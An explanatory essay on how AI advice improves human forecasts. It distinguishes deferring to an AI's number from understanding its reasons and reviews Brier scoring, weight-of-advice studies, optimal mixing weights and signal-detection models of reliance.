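# Deference versus understanding when AI advice improves human forecasts

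## What is the difference between adopting an AI's forecast and understanding it?

AI-assisted forecasting means consulting an AI model, usually a chatbot, before giving a probability or an estimate of something uncertain, such as whether a bill will become law or how high inflation will be in a year. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes forecasters who can ask the AI for a full forecast with its reasoning, ask for facts they lack, or submit their own prediction for criticism. In the experiment, people with a capable assistant made more accurate forecasts than people with a weaker one that gave no numerical predictions.

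AI advice can improve people's forecasts in two ways. Some people move toward the AI's number because they think the AI is good at the task, without following its reasoning. Others learn a fact or an argument from the AI and reason better with it. An average accuracy score does not separate the two groups, but the difference matters in practice because someone who has only adopted a number has little to fall back on when the AI is unavailable or wrong. Describing the difference more exactly requires some terms, mostly from weather forecasting and the psychology of advice.

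### Forecasts and their scores

A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes. For a quantity such as the inflation rate, it spreads probability over many values. For an event that either happens or does not, it is a single number between 0% and 100%.

Suppose a person is forecasting whether a parliament will pass a certain housing bill before the end of the year. Before consulting anything, she makes an unaided forecast of 40%. An AI's forecast is 70%. After reading it, she settles on a final forecast of 55%.

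The usual way to grade such numbers is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and a lower score is better. If the bill passes, a forecast of 40% scores (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36, and if it fails, (0.40 − 0)² = 0.16.

| Forecast | Score if the bill passes | Score if the bill fails |
|---|---|---|
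| 40% (unaided) | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 55% (final) | 0.2025 | 0.3025 |
| 70% (the AI's) | 0.09 | 0.49 |

Moving to 55% improves her score if the bill passes and worsens it if the bill fails. One outcome is weak evidence of whether she was wise to move, so researchers average the score over many questions. A person who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 on each.

Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He added up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and his values are exactly double those in the table. In his example of ten daily forecasts, it rained on three of the days. The forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale, while a forecaster who said 30% every day would have scored 0.42.

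Brier's main worry was that a bad grading system tempts forecasters into "playing the system", that is, into stating something other than what they think in order to get a better grade. A proper scoring rule removes the temptation. Under such a rule, a forecaster expects her best score when she states the probability she believes, and the rule is strictly proper if no other statement does equally well. (Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, set this out for forecasts of every kind. They treat scores as rewards, where higher is better, so the Brier score needs a minus sign to fit their formulas.)

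It is easy to check that the Brier score qualifies. Take someone who believes that the bill has a 70% chance and who is wondering what probability p to state. By her own lights, she has a 0.7 chance of scoring (1 − p)² and a 0.3 chance of scoring p², so she expects

0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.7)².

The second term is zero only when p is 0.7. Stating 70% gives her an expected score of 0.21. Stating 60% or 80% raises this to 0.22, and stating 100% raises it to 0.30. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring, she would expect 0.42 from stating 70% and only 0.30 from stating 100%, so she would have an incentive to exaggerate.

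The definition of a proper scoring rule refers only to what the forecaster believes and what she states. She therefore expects her best score when she reports her belief honestly, whether she worked it out herself or took it from an AI.

Calibration is a separate property that applies to a series of forecasts. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, give the standard test that among the cases to which a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.4, 40% should come true. A forecaster who passes can still be of little use. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain on each of Brier's ten days is perfectly calibrated, since it rained on three of them, but it doesn't help anyone choose a day for a picnic. Gneiting and Raftery therefore state the forecaster's goal as sharpness (forecasts that concentrate on few outcomes) subject to calibration. Someone who repeats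 a well-calibrated AI's numbers also becomes well calibrated, whatever she knows about the subject. Band and colleagues train a language model on the scores of the forecasts that its readers make after reading its text, where a reader can be a person or a model standing in for one.

### Measuring the move toward advice

Psychologists study the step from 40% to 55% with the judge-advisor procedure, which *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* credits to Sniezek and Buckley. The "judge" makes the decision, and the "advisor", a person or a machine, supplies the advice. The judge gives an unaided forecast, sees the advice, and then gives a final forecast. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses these three stages to study people who receive advice from several AIs, and checks between the stages that participants have read the AI's explanation.

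Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, used a very simple estimation task. Their 89 participants looked at a moving display of blue and orange pixels, estimated the proportion of each colour on a slider, saw a machine's recommendation, and answered again. The screen then showed the true proportion, so over many trials participants could learn how accurate they and the machine were. Someone forecasting in October whether a bill will pass by December has no such feedback and has to judge the advisor on other grounds.

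The standard measure of the move is the weight of advice, for which Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, give this formula:

weight of advice = (final forecast − unaided forecast) / (advice − unaided forecast)

In the example, the weight is (55 − 40) / (70 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she copied it. In the studies that Bailey and colleagues pooled, average weights ranged from 0.32 to 0.48, depending on how good the advisor seemed.

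The formula is unreliable when the advice is close to the unaided forecast. A person who starts at 68%, hears 70% and ends at 72% has a weight of 2, although she has hardly changed her mind. If she starts at exactly 70%, the formula divides by zero. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment with AI and human advisors, therefore excludes cases where the advice and the unaided forecast differ by less than five units, and limits the remaining ratios to the range from 0 to 1.

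Average weights can also mislead. Love and colleagues repeat Soll and Larrick's point that a person who ignores the advice 70% of the time and copies it the other 30% has an average weight of 0.3, the same as a person who moves three-tenths of the way toward it on every question. When Soll and Larrick plotted the individual weights, they found peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1.

A more basic limitation for this question is that the weight of advice measures how far a person moved their forecast, but not why. Love and colleagues treat the size of the move as a behavioural measure of trust, which seems reasonable in their task because the machine gave participants only a number to respond to. This interpretation is much less safe when the advice comes with reasons, because people will also change their forecasts in response to a good reason.

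### Three people at 55%

Imagine three people, Ruth, Paul and Nadia, who each start at 40% on the housing bill, consult the same AI and end at 55%.

Ruth reads only the number in the AI's forecast. She knows the AI has a good record on questions about legislation, but she thinks her own view has some value too, so she chooses the midpoint between the two forecasts.

Paul reads the AI's explanation and learns that in past years about 70% of bills at this stage became law by December. This is a base rate, the share of similar past cases in which the event happened. Paul had assumed it was much lower. He still thinks this bill is more contentious than most, so he raises his forecast only to 55%.

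Nadia understands the AI's argument and finds most of it better than her own. She also notices that the AI has missed that the bill's sponsor resigned this morning. She would now say 70% if not for the resignation, which lowers her forecast to 55%.

All three have a weight of advice of 0.5 and will score 0.2025 if the bill passes and 0.3025 if it fails. Anyone who has only their forecasts and the outcome cannot tell them apart, and averaging their scores over a hundred questions would not help if their forecasts kept matching.

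They differ in what they can do next. If the sponsor's successor promises a week later to bring the bill to a vote, Nadia knows which part of her estimate this affects and can raise the estimate accordingly, while Ruth has to go back to the AI. If someone asks about a transport bill at the same stage and no AI is available, Paul can start from the base rate, but Ruth has to start wherever she would have before. If the AI had confused the housing bill with an older one and said 95%, Ruth would have split the difference again and gone to 67.5%. Paul and Nadia might have caught the mistake, because they were reading the argument.

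Ruth is deferring to the AI when she moves toward its number because she trusts it, without using its reasons. Deference can be very valuable because it gives her a better number on this question, provided that the AI is available and good at such questions.

Understanding a forecast means grasping the reasons for it well enough to check it, adapt it to new facts and answer related questions without the AI. Philosophers similarly distinguish understanding from knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who knows that it is raining just by opening her eyes, but knows very little about why it is raining or what rain consists of. Understanding involves connections between pieces of knowledge that could otherwise be isolated. Several philosophers identify it by what a person can do, such as give the explanation herself and produce a similar one for a similar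 case.

### Knowing when to listen

Discernment is the ability to give the AI more weight when it is right than when it is wrong. Research on human-AI decisions calls a closely related idea "appropriate reliance", which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. People over-rely on the AI when they accept incorrect advice and under-rely on it when they reject correct advice.

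*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes a formal definition of reliance that separates how often people follow an AI from how well they judge when to follow it. An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why this separation is necessary. The AI gave correct advice on 75% of trials. In one condition, participants followed correct advice 67.8% of the time and overrode wrong advice 43.8% of the time. In another, they followed correct advice more often (77.4%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4%). These rates imply that participants responded correctly to the advice on about 62% of trials in the first condition and about 67% in the second. They did better in the second condition because they followed the AI more often and it was usually correct, not because they were better at distinguishing good advice from bad.

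"Right" and "wrong" need defining for probabilities, because a forecast of 70% does not contradict either outcome. One workable definition is that the AI is right on a question if its forecast is closer to the outcome than the person's own. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) takes this approach to numerical estimates, where switching to an incorrect answer still counts as good reliance if it is less wrong than the person's original answer.

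Suppose a person says 40% and the AI says 70% on each of two bills, one of which will pass and one of which will fail. If she gives the AI a weight of 0.5 on both, she forecasts 55% each time and her squared error averages 0.2525. If she gives it 0.8 on the bill that passes and 0.2 on the bill that fails, she forecasts 64% and 46%, and her squared error averages about 0.171. Her average weight is 0.5 in both cases, so all of the improvement comes from giving the AI more weight when its forecast is closer to the outcome. She could do that by luck on two bills, so discernment can be identified only over a good number of questions.

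A person can have discernment without much understanding. If Ruth tracked the AI's accuracy and found that it did badly on bills in small countries, she could trust it less on those bills. Her scores would probably improve, even though she would know no more about why any bill passes.

### Mixed cases

Ruth, Paul and Nadia are simpler examples than real forecasters. Paul trusted the base rate without counting the past bills, but he judged for himself what it implied for this bill, so he deferred on a fact and understood its relevance. Nadia relied on the AI for most of the argument that would have brought her to 70%. Hardly anyone could forecast without relying on other sources in this way, and it would be too strict to say that Paul understands nothing because he did not check the records.

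The mixture of deference and understanding probably also changes from one question to the next. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that on especially hard questions people may be more likely to "simply defer" to the machine's prediction without examining it. Agreement may have a similar effect. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people looked less critically at an AI's reasoning when they already agreed with its conclusion. A person whose own forecast is 70% may accept a poor argument from an AI that also says 70%, and the weight of advice will not show this because the two forecasts already matched.

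A forecaster can both adopt an AI's forecast and understand it in a single revision. Suppose the base rate alone would have moved Paul from 40% to 50%, and he added another five points because the AI's overall forecast was still 70%. Ten of his fifteen points then come from a reason he understands and five from trust in the AI. His final forecast of 55% doesn't show this split, and he may not know it himself. To measure it, an experimenter has to collect something besides his initial and final forecasts, such as the forecast Paul makes when he has seen the base rate but not the AI's 70%.

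## How far do people move toward advice?

Most of what psychologists know about advice-taking comes from experiments done before chatbots existed, in which the advisor gave only a number. These experiments are directly relevant to deference because participants were given no reasons to understand. Those who moved toward the number did so mostly because they thought it might be better than their own. Participants usually moved less than halfway from their own estimate toward the advisor's.

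### The early experiments

Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking advice*, trained participants to a low, medium or high level on a judgment task, then stopped giving them feedback and made advice available. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, reports that participants moved about 20–30% of the way toward the advice. Even experienced participants took some advice from novices, apparently because they were reluctant to reject help outright. They also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, which *Taking advice* explains as a way of sharing responsibility when a mistake would be serious. Neither motive has much to do with accuracy, although participants did take more advice from people with more experience than themselves.

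In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) called the tendency to favour one's own view "egocentric discounting". In their first study, students estimated the dates of 15 historical events, such as the discovery of the Dead Sea scrolls, saw another person's estimate for each, and answered again. They earned a small bonus for each estimate that was more accurate than average. They gave good advice more weight than poor advice, but discounted both. They also formed opinions of their advisors quickly, and an advisor could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

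Those students saw the correct answer after each question. Yaniv later ran a similar experiment without this feedback, using 30 students and advice drawn at random from other students' estimates. The average weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 participants averaged below 0.5. Their advisors were at least as accurate as they were, with an average error of about 50 years compared with 56.

The more knowledgeable half of the group gave advice a weight of 0.20 and the less knowledgeable half gave it 0.33, so people seem to have some idea of how much help they need. In a second experiment, Yaniv varied the distance between the advice and the participant's own answer. Knowledgeable participants gave nearby advice a weight of 0.33 and distant advice only 0.17, as if they took a large disagreement to mean that the advisor was wrong. The less knowledgeable participants showed no such decline.

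In a third experiment, a computer created the advice by adding years to each participant's answer or subtracting them, so that half of the advice pointed toward the truth and half away from it. Participants gave more weight to the advice that pointed toward the truth, even though they were given no reasons for it. Among knowledgeable participants, for example, advice at a middling distance from their own answer got a weight of 0.33 when it was helpful and 0.23 when it was not. Yaniv attributes this to participants finding more support in their memories for the helpful advice. People can therefore do some thinking about advice even when it is only a number, so even these experiments do not measure deference alone.

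### How much the average varies

The meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues pooled 346 results from 129 datasets, with 17,296 participants. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024) reports its overall average weight on advice as 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.42. The weight ranged from 0.32 to 0.48 depending on how the advisor was described, and neutral descriptions produced a weight of 0.37. The advisor's description was the only factor tested that independently predicted the overall weight. Age, gender and the individualism of the participants' culture made no detectable difference.

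A description of the source can be wrong. Bailey and colleagues warn that people may give too little weight to accurate advice from an unimpressive source and too much to inaccurate advice from an impressive one.

Individual studies fall well outside the range from 0.32 to 0.48. In three experiments on forecasting coffee sales, the average weights were between 0.51 and 0.68. Løhre and Halkjelsvik found an average of 0.58 among 49 contestants on a Norwegian television show, who estimated things like how many metres a cow walks in 24 hours. Unlike most laboratory participants, the contestants decided when to ask for advice, could win up to about $10,000 and answered in public. Any of these differences could have raised the weight.

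The contestants may still have discounted advice. Some of it was the average answer of viewers in their home town, usually hundreds or thousands of people. A weight of 0.5 treats everyone equally only when the advice represents one person of equal ability. If the advice is the average of just four independent people, each as good as the contestant, equal treatment means a weight of 0.8.

### Why do people discount advice?

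Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own estimates but not for the advisor's, so their own seem better supported. This fits the finding that people who knew more discounted advice more, since they presumably had more evidence in mind for their own answers.

Another explanation is that people overrate themselves. Yaniv objects that self-regard alone would not make them respond to the quality of the advice or to the limits of their own knowledge. Self-regard therefore cannot be the only cause, but someone who overrates herself by the same amount on every question would still listen more when she knew less. Yaniv's case against a third explanation, that people feel committed to their first answers, seems stronger. His participants typed their answers privately and did not have to justify them, so they had little to lose by changing an answer.

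*Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011) compares two similar tasks. Participants often ignored advice when they revised their own estimate but averaged when they combined other people's estimates, although they had received identical feedback about past accuracy. Both Yaniv's explanation and the self-regard explanation would predict this difference, because a person combining two strangers' estimates has no private access to the reasons for either and no pride in either.

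Other writers doubt that discounting advice is a mistake. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, part of a thesis on advice-taking, accepts that participants would earn more in these experiments if they took more advice, but argues that trusting too much can do serious harm outside the laboratory and that people bring their everyday habits into the experiments. Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world* gives an evolutionary version of this argument, in which favouring one's own beliefs protects against people who want to mislead, and exchanging arguments helps people accept some of the good advice that this caution would otherwise lead them to reject.

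The effect of an AI's explanation should depend on why people discount advice. If they discount it because they cannot see what supports it, a good explanation should lead them to give it more weight. If they discount it because they overrate themselves, an explanation may do little. If they are guarding against manipulation, its effect depends largely on whether they think the AI has a motive to mislead them.

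### Declining, adopting or compromising

In all of these explanations, discounting is a matter of degree, but the peaks that Soll and Larrick (2009) found at 0, 0.5 and 1 suggest that many people simply keep their own estimate, average it with the advice, or adopt the advice.

Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, present a model with two stages. In the first stage a person makes a discrete choice: she declines the advice (a weight of 0), adopts it (a weight of 1) or compromises. Only if she compromises does she reach the second stage, where she decides how far to move. Her average weight is then

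average weight = P(adopt) + P(compromise) × average weight when compromising.

Suppose one group rejects the advice half of the time, adopts it fully 10% of the time and otherwise moves halfway toward it. Its average weight on the advice is 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.30. A second group rejects the advice 10% of the time and otherwise moves one-third of the way, so its average is also 0.90 × ⅓ = 0.30. A designer who wanted people to use the advice more would mainly have to reduce outright rejection in the first group and increase the size of the adjustments in the second.

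The model uses one regression for the probabilities of the three choices and another for the size of the compromise, so a factor such as the advisor's competence can affect either stage or both. Himmelstein and Budescu applied it to data from *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, in which participants estimated the distances between European capitals. Participants gave little weight to advice that was very different from their own answer or very similar to it. In the model, the low weight on similar advice comes from the first stage, where people decline the advice. A person who has said 1,000 kilometres and hears 1,010 may not think it worth changing her answer.

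In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues applied the same kind of model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. The results varied a great deal between studies, though, and in some of them participants declined advice more often than they compromised.

The model describes how people revise their forecasts, but not why. Ruth, Paul and Nadia all moved from 40% to 55% on the housing bill, so all three would count as compromising.

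### Advice from machines

In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people avoid algorithms after seeing them err, and named this "algorithm aversion". Participants who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to stake their bonus on it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported a seemingly opposite effect, "algorithm appreciation". Their participants gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

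The two findings are compatible, because the first is about people who have seen the algorithm make mistakes. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that human advisors also lose a good reputation easily, but Dietvorst and colleagues argued that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Someone who asks an AI about events that are months away will see few of its errors at first. If aversion depends on seeing errors, her situation is probably closer to the one Logg and colleagues studied.

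Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed the data of Logg and colleagues with the two-stage model. Both lay people and experts preferred the algorithm at the first stage, where they were more likely to adopt its advice outright. The preference did not come from how far they moved when they compromised. Himmelstein and Budescu also reanalysed their own earlier study of judgmental forecasting and found a first-stage preference for algorithmic advice on forecasts with a long time horizon, which their original analysis had missed. Outright adoption is the revision that looks most like pure deference, so this is some evidence that people defer more readily to a machine, although a person can also adopt a number because she has checked it and agrees.

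Professionals can give an algorithm substantial weight too. In a study by Pálfi and colleagues that Løhre and Halkjelsvik describe, general practitioners estimated the probability of cancer from descriptions of patients and then saw a validated risk algorithm's estimate. On average, they gave the algorithm's estimate a weight of 0.54. The patients were hypothetical, so nothing was at stake.

### A forecasting game with AI advice

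Liu and Sinchaisri's *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* gives more recent numbers. Its 69 participants played city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a municipal grant programme. They made a forecast, saw advice and forecast again, and the final forecast counted for 75% of the score. The advice was labelled "enterprise AI", "personal AI" or "human expert", but the researchers had fixed every number in advance, so the experiment concerns how people respond to numbers they believe come from an AI.

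Liu and Sinchaisri summarise the same revisions in two ways, with strikingly different results.

| Label on the advice | Pooled weight (95% interval) | Average of individual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 (0.42 to 0.79) | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 (0.36 to 0.70) | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 (0.37 to 0.71) | 0.44 |

The right-hand column shows the result of the usual formula for each round, averaged first for each participant and then across participants. The pooled weight is the single number that predicts all the revisions with the smallest total squared error, so each round counts in proportion to the squared distance between the first forecast and the advice.

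Suppose a participant is 10 units from the advice in one round and moves 2 units toward it, which gives a weight of 0.2. In another round she is 100 units away and moves 70, which gives a weight of 0.7. The average of the two weights is 0.45. The pooled calculation counts the second round 100 times as much as the first, so the pooled weight is (1 × 0.2 + 100 × 0.7) / 101, or about 0.70.

The gap between the columns implies that participants moved a larger share of the way toward the advice when it was far from their first forecast. Yaniv found the reverse among his knowledgeable participants. One possible reason is that people with a poor first forecast knew they were guessing. The pooled weight better reflects the large revisions, which matter most for the size of the errors, while the individual average better reflects what a participant typically does.

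The table does not show whether people prefer machines. Enterprise AI comes first by one measure and last by the other, and none of the differences between the individual averages is statistically significant. The labels also appeared on different tasks in a fixed order, so any difference could come from the tasks.

In pooled estimates, participants who saw advice from both AIs gave their own first forecasts a weight of 0.35, the enterprise AI's advice 0.37 and the personal AI's advice 0.28. Keeping weight on one's own forecast can make the final forecast less accurate. In some later rounds, the researchers set the enterprise AI's advice as far above the true answer as the personal AI's advice was below it, or the reverse, so the midpoint of the two was always exactly right. Participants still missed by 24.9 units on average in these rounds, compared with 30.3 with ordinary advice, and the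 difference was too uncertain to show that balancing the advice helped.

Participants also differed in whether they got advice at all. In ten rounds they could see the personal AI's forecast only if they typed a code within a time limit. Twenty of the 69 never got it, and three got it every time. The weight of advice does not measure the behavior of people who do not consult the advisor.

### When the AI gives no number

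*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) studied AI advice that gives only the more likely outcome (a DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the information). The 377 participants looked at photographs of faces, stated the probability that each person was over 21, and then saw an AI's verdict, "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21". They could then revise their probability. Some participants received details of the AI's training and accuracy, and the rest were told nothing about either.

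Weight of advice can't be calculated here because the advice was a verdict, not a number. Across 60,252 pairs of beliefs, people moved an average of 7 percentage points toward the verdict. They moved furthest when they had been confident of the opposite, less when they had been unsure, and hardly at all when they had already been confident of the same thing. After an "over 21" verdict, the average revision was indistinguishable from zero among people who had already put the probability above about 62%. Fewer than half of the participants showed such a cut-off individually.

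Someone who follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, would behave differently. Suppose she believes the AI is three times as likely to say "over 21" about a person who is over 21 as about one who is not. Hearing "over 21" should then triple her odds that the person is over 21, raising her probability from 5% to about 14%, from 50% to 75%, or from 70% to 87.5%. She moves most when she is unsure, and she also becomes more confident when the AI agrees with her.

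Kovach and colleagues predicted held-out data better with a rule in which a person treats the AI's verdict as a statement her belief should satisfy. If she puts the chance of "over 21" at 20% and hears "more likely over 21", the nearest belief that fits is 50%, and she moves part of the way there. If she starts at 70%, her belief already fits, so she doesn't change it. The researchers do not claim that people actually reason this way, but the participants' behaviour suggests that people use an AI's verdict mainly as a correction and make little use of it when it agrees with them. The same patterns appeared whether or not participants had details of the AI's accuracy.

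### What the weight of advice cannot show

The weight of advice is least reliable when the person and the AI nearly agree, which is why Liu and Sinchaisri dropped rounds with a small gap between the two forecasts. Including every nonzero gap, or only gaps of at least ten units, changed the individual averages by a few hundredths at most. But forecasts in their game could range from 0 to 1,000. On a scale from 0% to 100%, small gaps will be much more common, and dropping them removes many of the cases in which the person and the AI agree.

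People may also change their forecasts simply because they are asked twice. Liu and Sinchaisri point out that they had no group that forecast twice without advice, so some of the movement toward the advice in their data could be changes people would have made anyway.

Even a stable, carefully measured weight of 0.5 can reflect trust in the advisor, persuasion by the advisor's reasons, a habit of splitting the difference in any disagreement, or the reluctance to reject help that Harvey and Fischer's experienced participants seemed to show with novices. Advisors in the older experiments gave no arguments, so the average weight of 0.39 in those experiments is a poor baseline for chatbots that explain their forecasts. If people move 60% of the way toward a chatbot's forecast, the additional movement could come from greater trust in AI, the chatbot's reasons, or both.

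## How much accuracy can copying alone produce?

Ruth, who reads only the AI's number, can improve her forecasts a great deal without considering any arguments. A researcher needs to know how much people who consult an AI would have gained by mechanically mixing its forecasts with their own before crediting them with better reasoning. For the Brier score, simple algebra gives this gain exactly.

### Two sources of improvement

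Call the unaided forecast h, the AI's advice a, the weight of advice w and the outcome (1 or 0) y. The final forecast is h + w(a − h), so its error is a weighted average of the two original errors:

final error = (1 − w)(h − y) + w(a − y)

Squaring this and subtracting it from (h − y)², the score of the unaided forecast, gives the improvement:

improvement = w × ((h − y)² − (a − y)²) + w(1 − w)(a − h)²

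The first term is how much better the AI's forecast scored than the person's on this question, multiplied by how far the person moved toward it. This term is negative when the AI's forecast was worse. The second term is the benefit of averaging, which is never negative and does not depend on the outcome. Squared penalties grow faster than the errors themselves, so a compromise always has a smaller penalty than the average of the two forecasts' penalties. This benefit is largest at a weight of 0.5 and disappears at 0 and 1, where there is no compromise.

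On the housing bill, where the person moved halfway from 40% to the AI's 70%, the two terms are:

| | Bill passes | Bill fails |
|---|---|---|
| AI's superiority | 0.5 × (0.36 − 0.09) = +0.135 | 0.5 × (0.16 − 0.49) = −0.165 |
| Averaging | 0.25 × 0.30² = +0.0225 | 0.25 × 0.30² = +0.0225 |
| Improvement | +0.1575 | −0.1425 |

These totals match the changes in her Brier score. Suppose she faces many such bills and 55% of them pass. Her 40% and the AI's 70% are then equally far from that rate, and the first term averages to zero. Her score still improves by 0.0225 per question, although the AI is no more accurate than she is and she has learned nothing about any of the bills.

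### The best fixed weight

Over many questions, the average improvement from a fixed weight is w times the difference between the person's and the AI's average Brier scores, plus w(1 − w) times the average squared gap between their forecasts. The weight that makes this as large as possible is

best weight = ½ + (person's score − AI's score) / (2 × average squared gap).

If the person and the AI are equally accurate, the best weight on the AI's forecast is one half. The more accurate the AI is relative to the person, the further the person should move toward its forecast. A given difference in accuracy justifies a larger move when the two forecasts are usually close together.

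The same result can be put in terms of error sizes. Assume both forecasters are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero. Let H be the typical size of the person's error and A the typical size of the AI's (the square roots of their average Brier scores), and let r be the correlation between their errors. Then

best weight = (H² − rHA) / (H² + A² − 2rHA).

This reaches 1 when r = A/H. At that correlation or any higher one, no compromise does better than copying the AI outright. (Above it, the formula gives a weight greater than 1, which means going past the AI's forecast, away from one's own.)

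Suppose the AI already has all the information behind the person's forecast and uses it well. Her forecast then doesn't help predict the AI's errors, and the correlation exactly equals the threshold, A/H. So if a compromise beats copying, her forecast must contain useful information that the AI's lacks, such as Nadia's news of the sponsor's resignation.

If a person's average Brier score is 0.16 and an AI's is 0.09, then H is 0.4 and A is 0.3. Copying is best when the correlation is at least 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. At a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the AI's forecast is (0.16 − 0.06) / (0.16 + 0.09 − 0.12), or about 0.77. The table gives the average Brier score for various fixed weights.

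| Weight on the AI | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.75 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignoring it) | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| 0.39 | 0.102 | 0.116 | 0.125 |
| 0.77 | 0.083 | 0.094 | 0.100 |
| 1 (copying it) | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

The weight of 0.39 is the average Bailey and colleagues found across the advice-taking literature. At a correlation of 0.5, a forecaster who gives the AI's advice this weight gets about three-quarters of the improvement that the best fixed weight would give. At 0.9 she gets only about half, because averaging helps little and nearly all of the gain has to come from the AI's greater accuracy.

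The person's and the AI's forecast errors are likely to be highly correlated for yes-or-no events. When a bill that everyone expected to pass fails, both are wrong in the same direction, even if they reasoned independently. Outright copying is therefore the best fixed policy more often than it would be if their errors were uncorrelated.

### A benchmark for discernment

A person who can tell good advice from bad can beat any of these mixtures by moving further toward the AI's forecast on the questions where the AI is right. To see whether she does, a researcher can calculate the average weight she gives the AI, apply it to every question, and compare the resulting scores with those of her actual final forecasts. This constant-weight benchmark reflects her overall trust in the AI but does not adjust for the quality of the advice on each question.

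In the earlier example of two bills, the person who gave the AI a weight of 0.8 on one bill and 0.2 on the other beats someone who gives it 0.5 on both by about 0.082.

The comparison is slightly unfair to her, because varying the weight itself reduces accuracy. Her varied weights gained 0.090 by going in the right direction but lost 0.008 in averaging, which helps most at a weight of 0.5. The loss can be much larger for people who switch between ignoring the AI and copying it, as many of Soll and Larrick's participants did. In the numerical case above, with a correlation of 0.5, a person who copies the AI on a random 39% of questions and ignores it on the rest scores 0.133, while a steady weight of 0.39 scores 0.102. She could therefore have some discernment and still fall short of the benchmark. A researcher can correct for this by randomly shuffling her weights among the questions and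 checking whether her actual arrangement scores better than the shuffled ones.

The benchmark shows how much of an improvement can be explained by a general willingness to move toward the AI. It does not show whether a forecaster understood the AI's reasons. She could beat it just by using a record of the AI's past failures. She might also follow every argument but fail to beat it because she still moves halfway toward the AI each time.

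### Following right and wrong advice

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, similarly separate general willingness from discernment for yes-or-no decisions. They reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks including skin cancer diagnosis, fake video detection and predicting whether an offender would be rearrested. Yes and no can't be averaged, so a person who disagrees with the AI either keeps her answer or switches.

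Their model comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a real signal from noise. Here the signal is correct advice. The hit rate is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they disagree with it and it is right, and the false-alarm rate is how often they switch when it is wrong. If P is the person's unaided accuracy and Q the AI's, and people never change an answer that the AI agrees with, then

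accuracy with advice = PQ + P(1 − Q)(1 − false-alarm rate) + (1 − P)Q × hit rate.

The three parts are the cases where the person and the AI were both right from the start, those where she rightly kept her own answer despite the AI's advice, and those where she rightly switched to the AI's answer.

The model then uses the two rates to calculate discrimination, d′, and bias, c. It first converts each rate to a z-score, its position on a standard normal curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1). Discrimination is the z-score of the hit rate minus that of the false-alarm rate, so someone who follows right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of 0. Bias is the negative of the average of the two z-scores and is positive for people who tend to reject advice of either kind.

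Averaged over the ten datasets, people switched to correct advice 34% of the time and to incorrect advice 20% of the time. These rates imply a weak ability to tell correct advice from incorrect (d′ of about 0.43) and a strong tendency for people to keep their own answers (c of about 0.63).

We can roughly estimate how much each of these affected accuracy. The AI disagreed with the person and was right in 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%. Switching at the observed rates gains about 7.1 percentage points of accuracy from the first group and loses 2.6 from the second, for a net gain of 4.5. People switched in about 29% of disagreements. Had they switched at random at that rate, they would have gained only 2.3 points, so their discernment roughly doubled the benefit of the advice. But they would have gained more on average, 8 points, by copying the AI every time without using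 any discernment.

These figures are rough because they use rounded averages over very different tasks. In four of the ten datasets, different people made the aided and unaided decisions, so Berger and colleagues had to infer the switching rates from group averages. How much people would gain just by accepting more advice also varies with the task. In a dataset of fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, so people mainly needed to accept more advice. In a dataset of book reviews, people were slightly more accurate than the AI (88% versus 84%), and being more willing to follow it would not have helped them much unless they also got better at telling when it was right.

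### Keeping the judgments separate

If people use advice this poorly, it may be better not to show it to them. Berger and colleagues compare ordinary advice with a procedure in which nobody has to decide how far to trust the AI. A person and an AI each make a decision without seeing the other's. If they agree, their decision is final, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer either breaks the tie.

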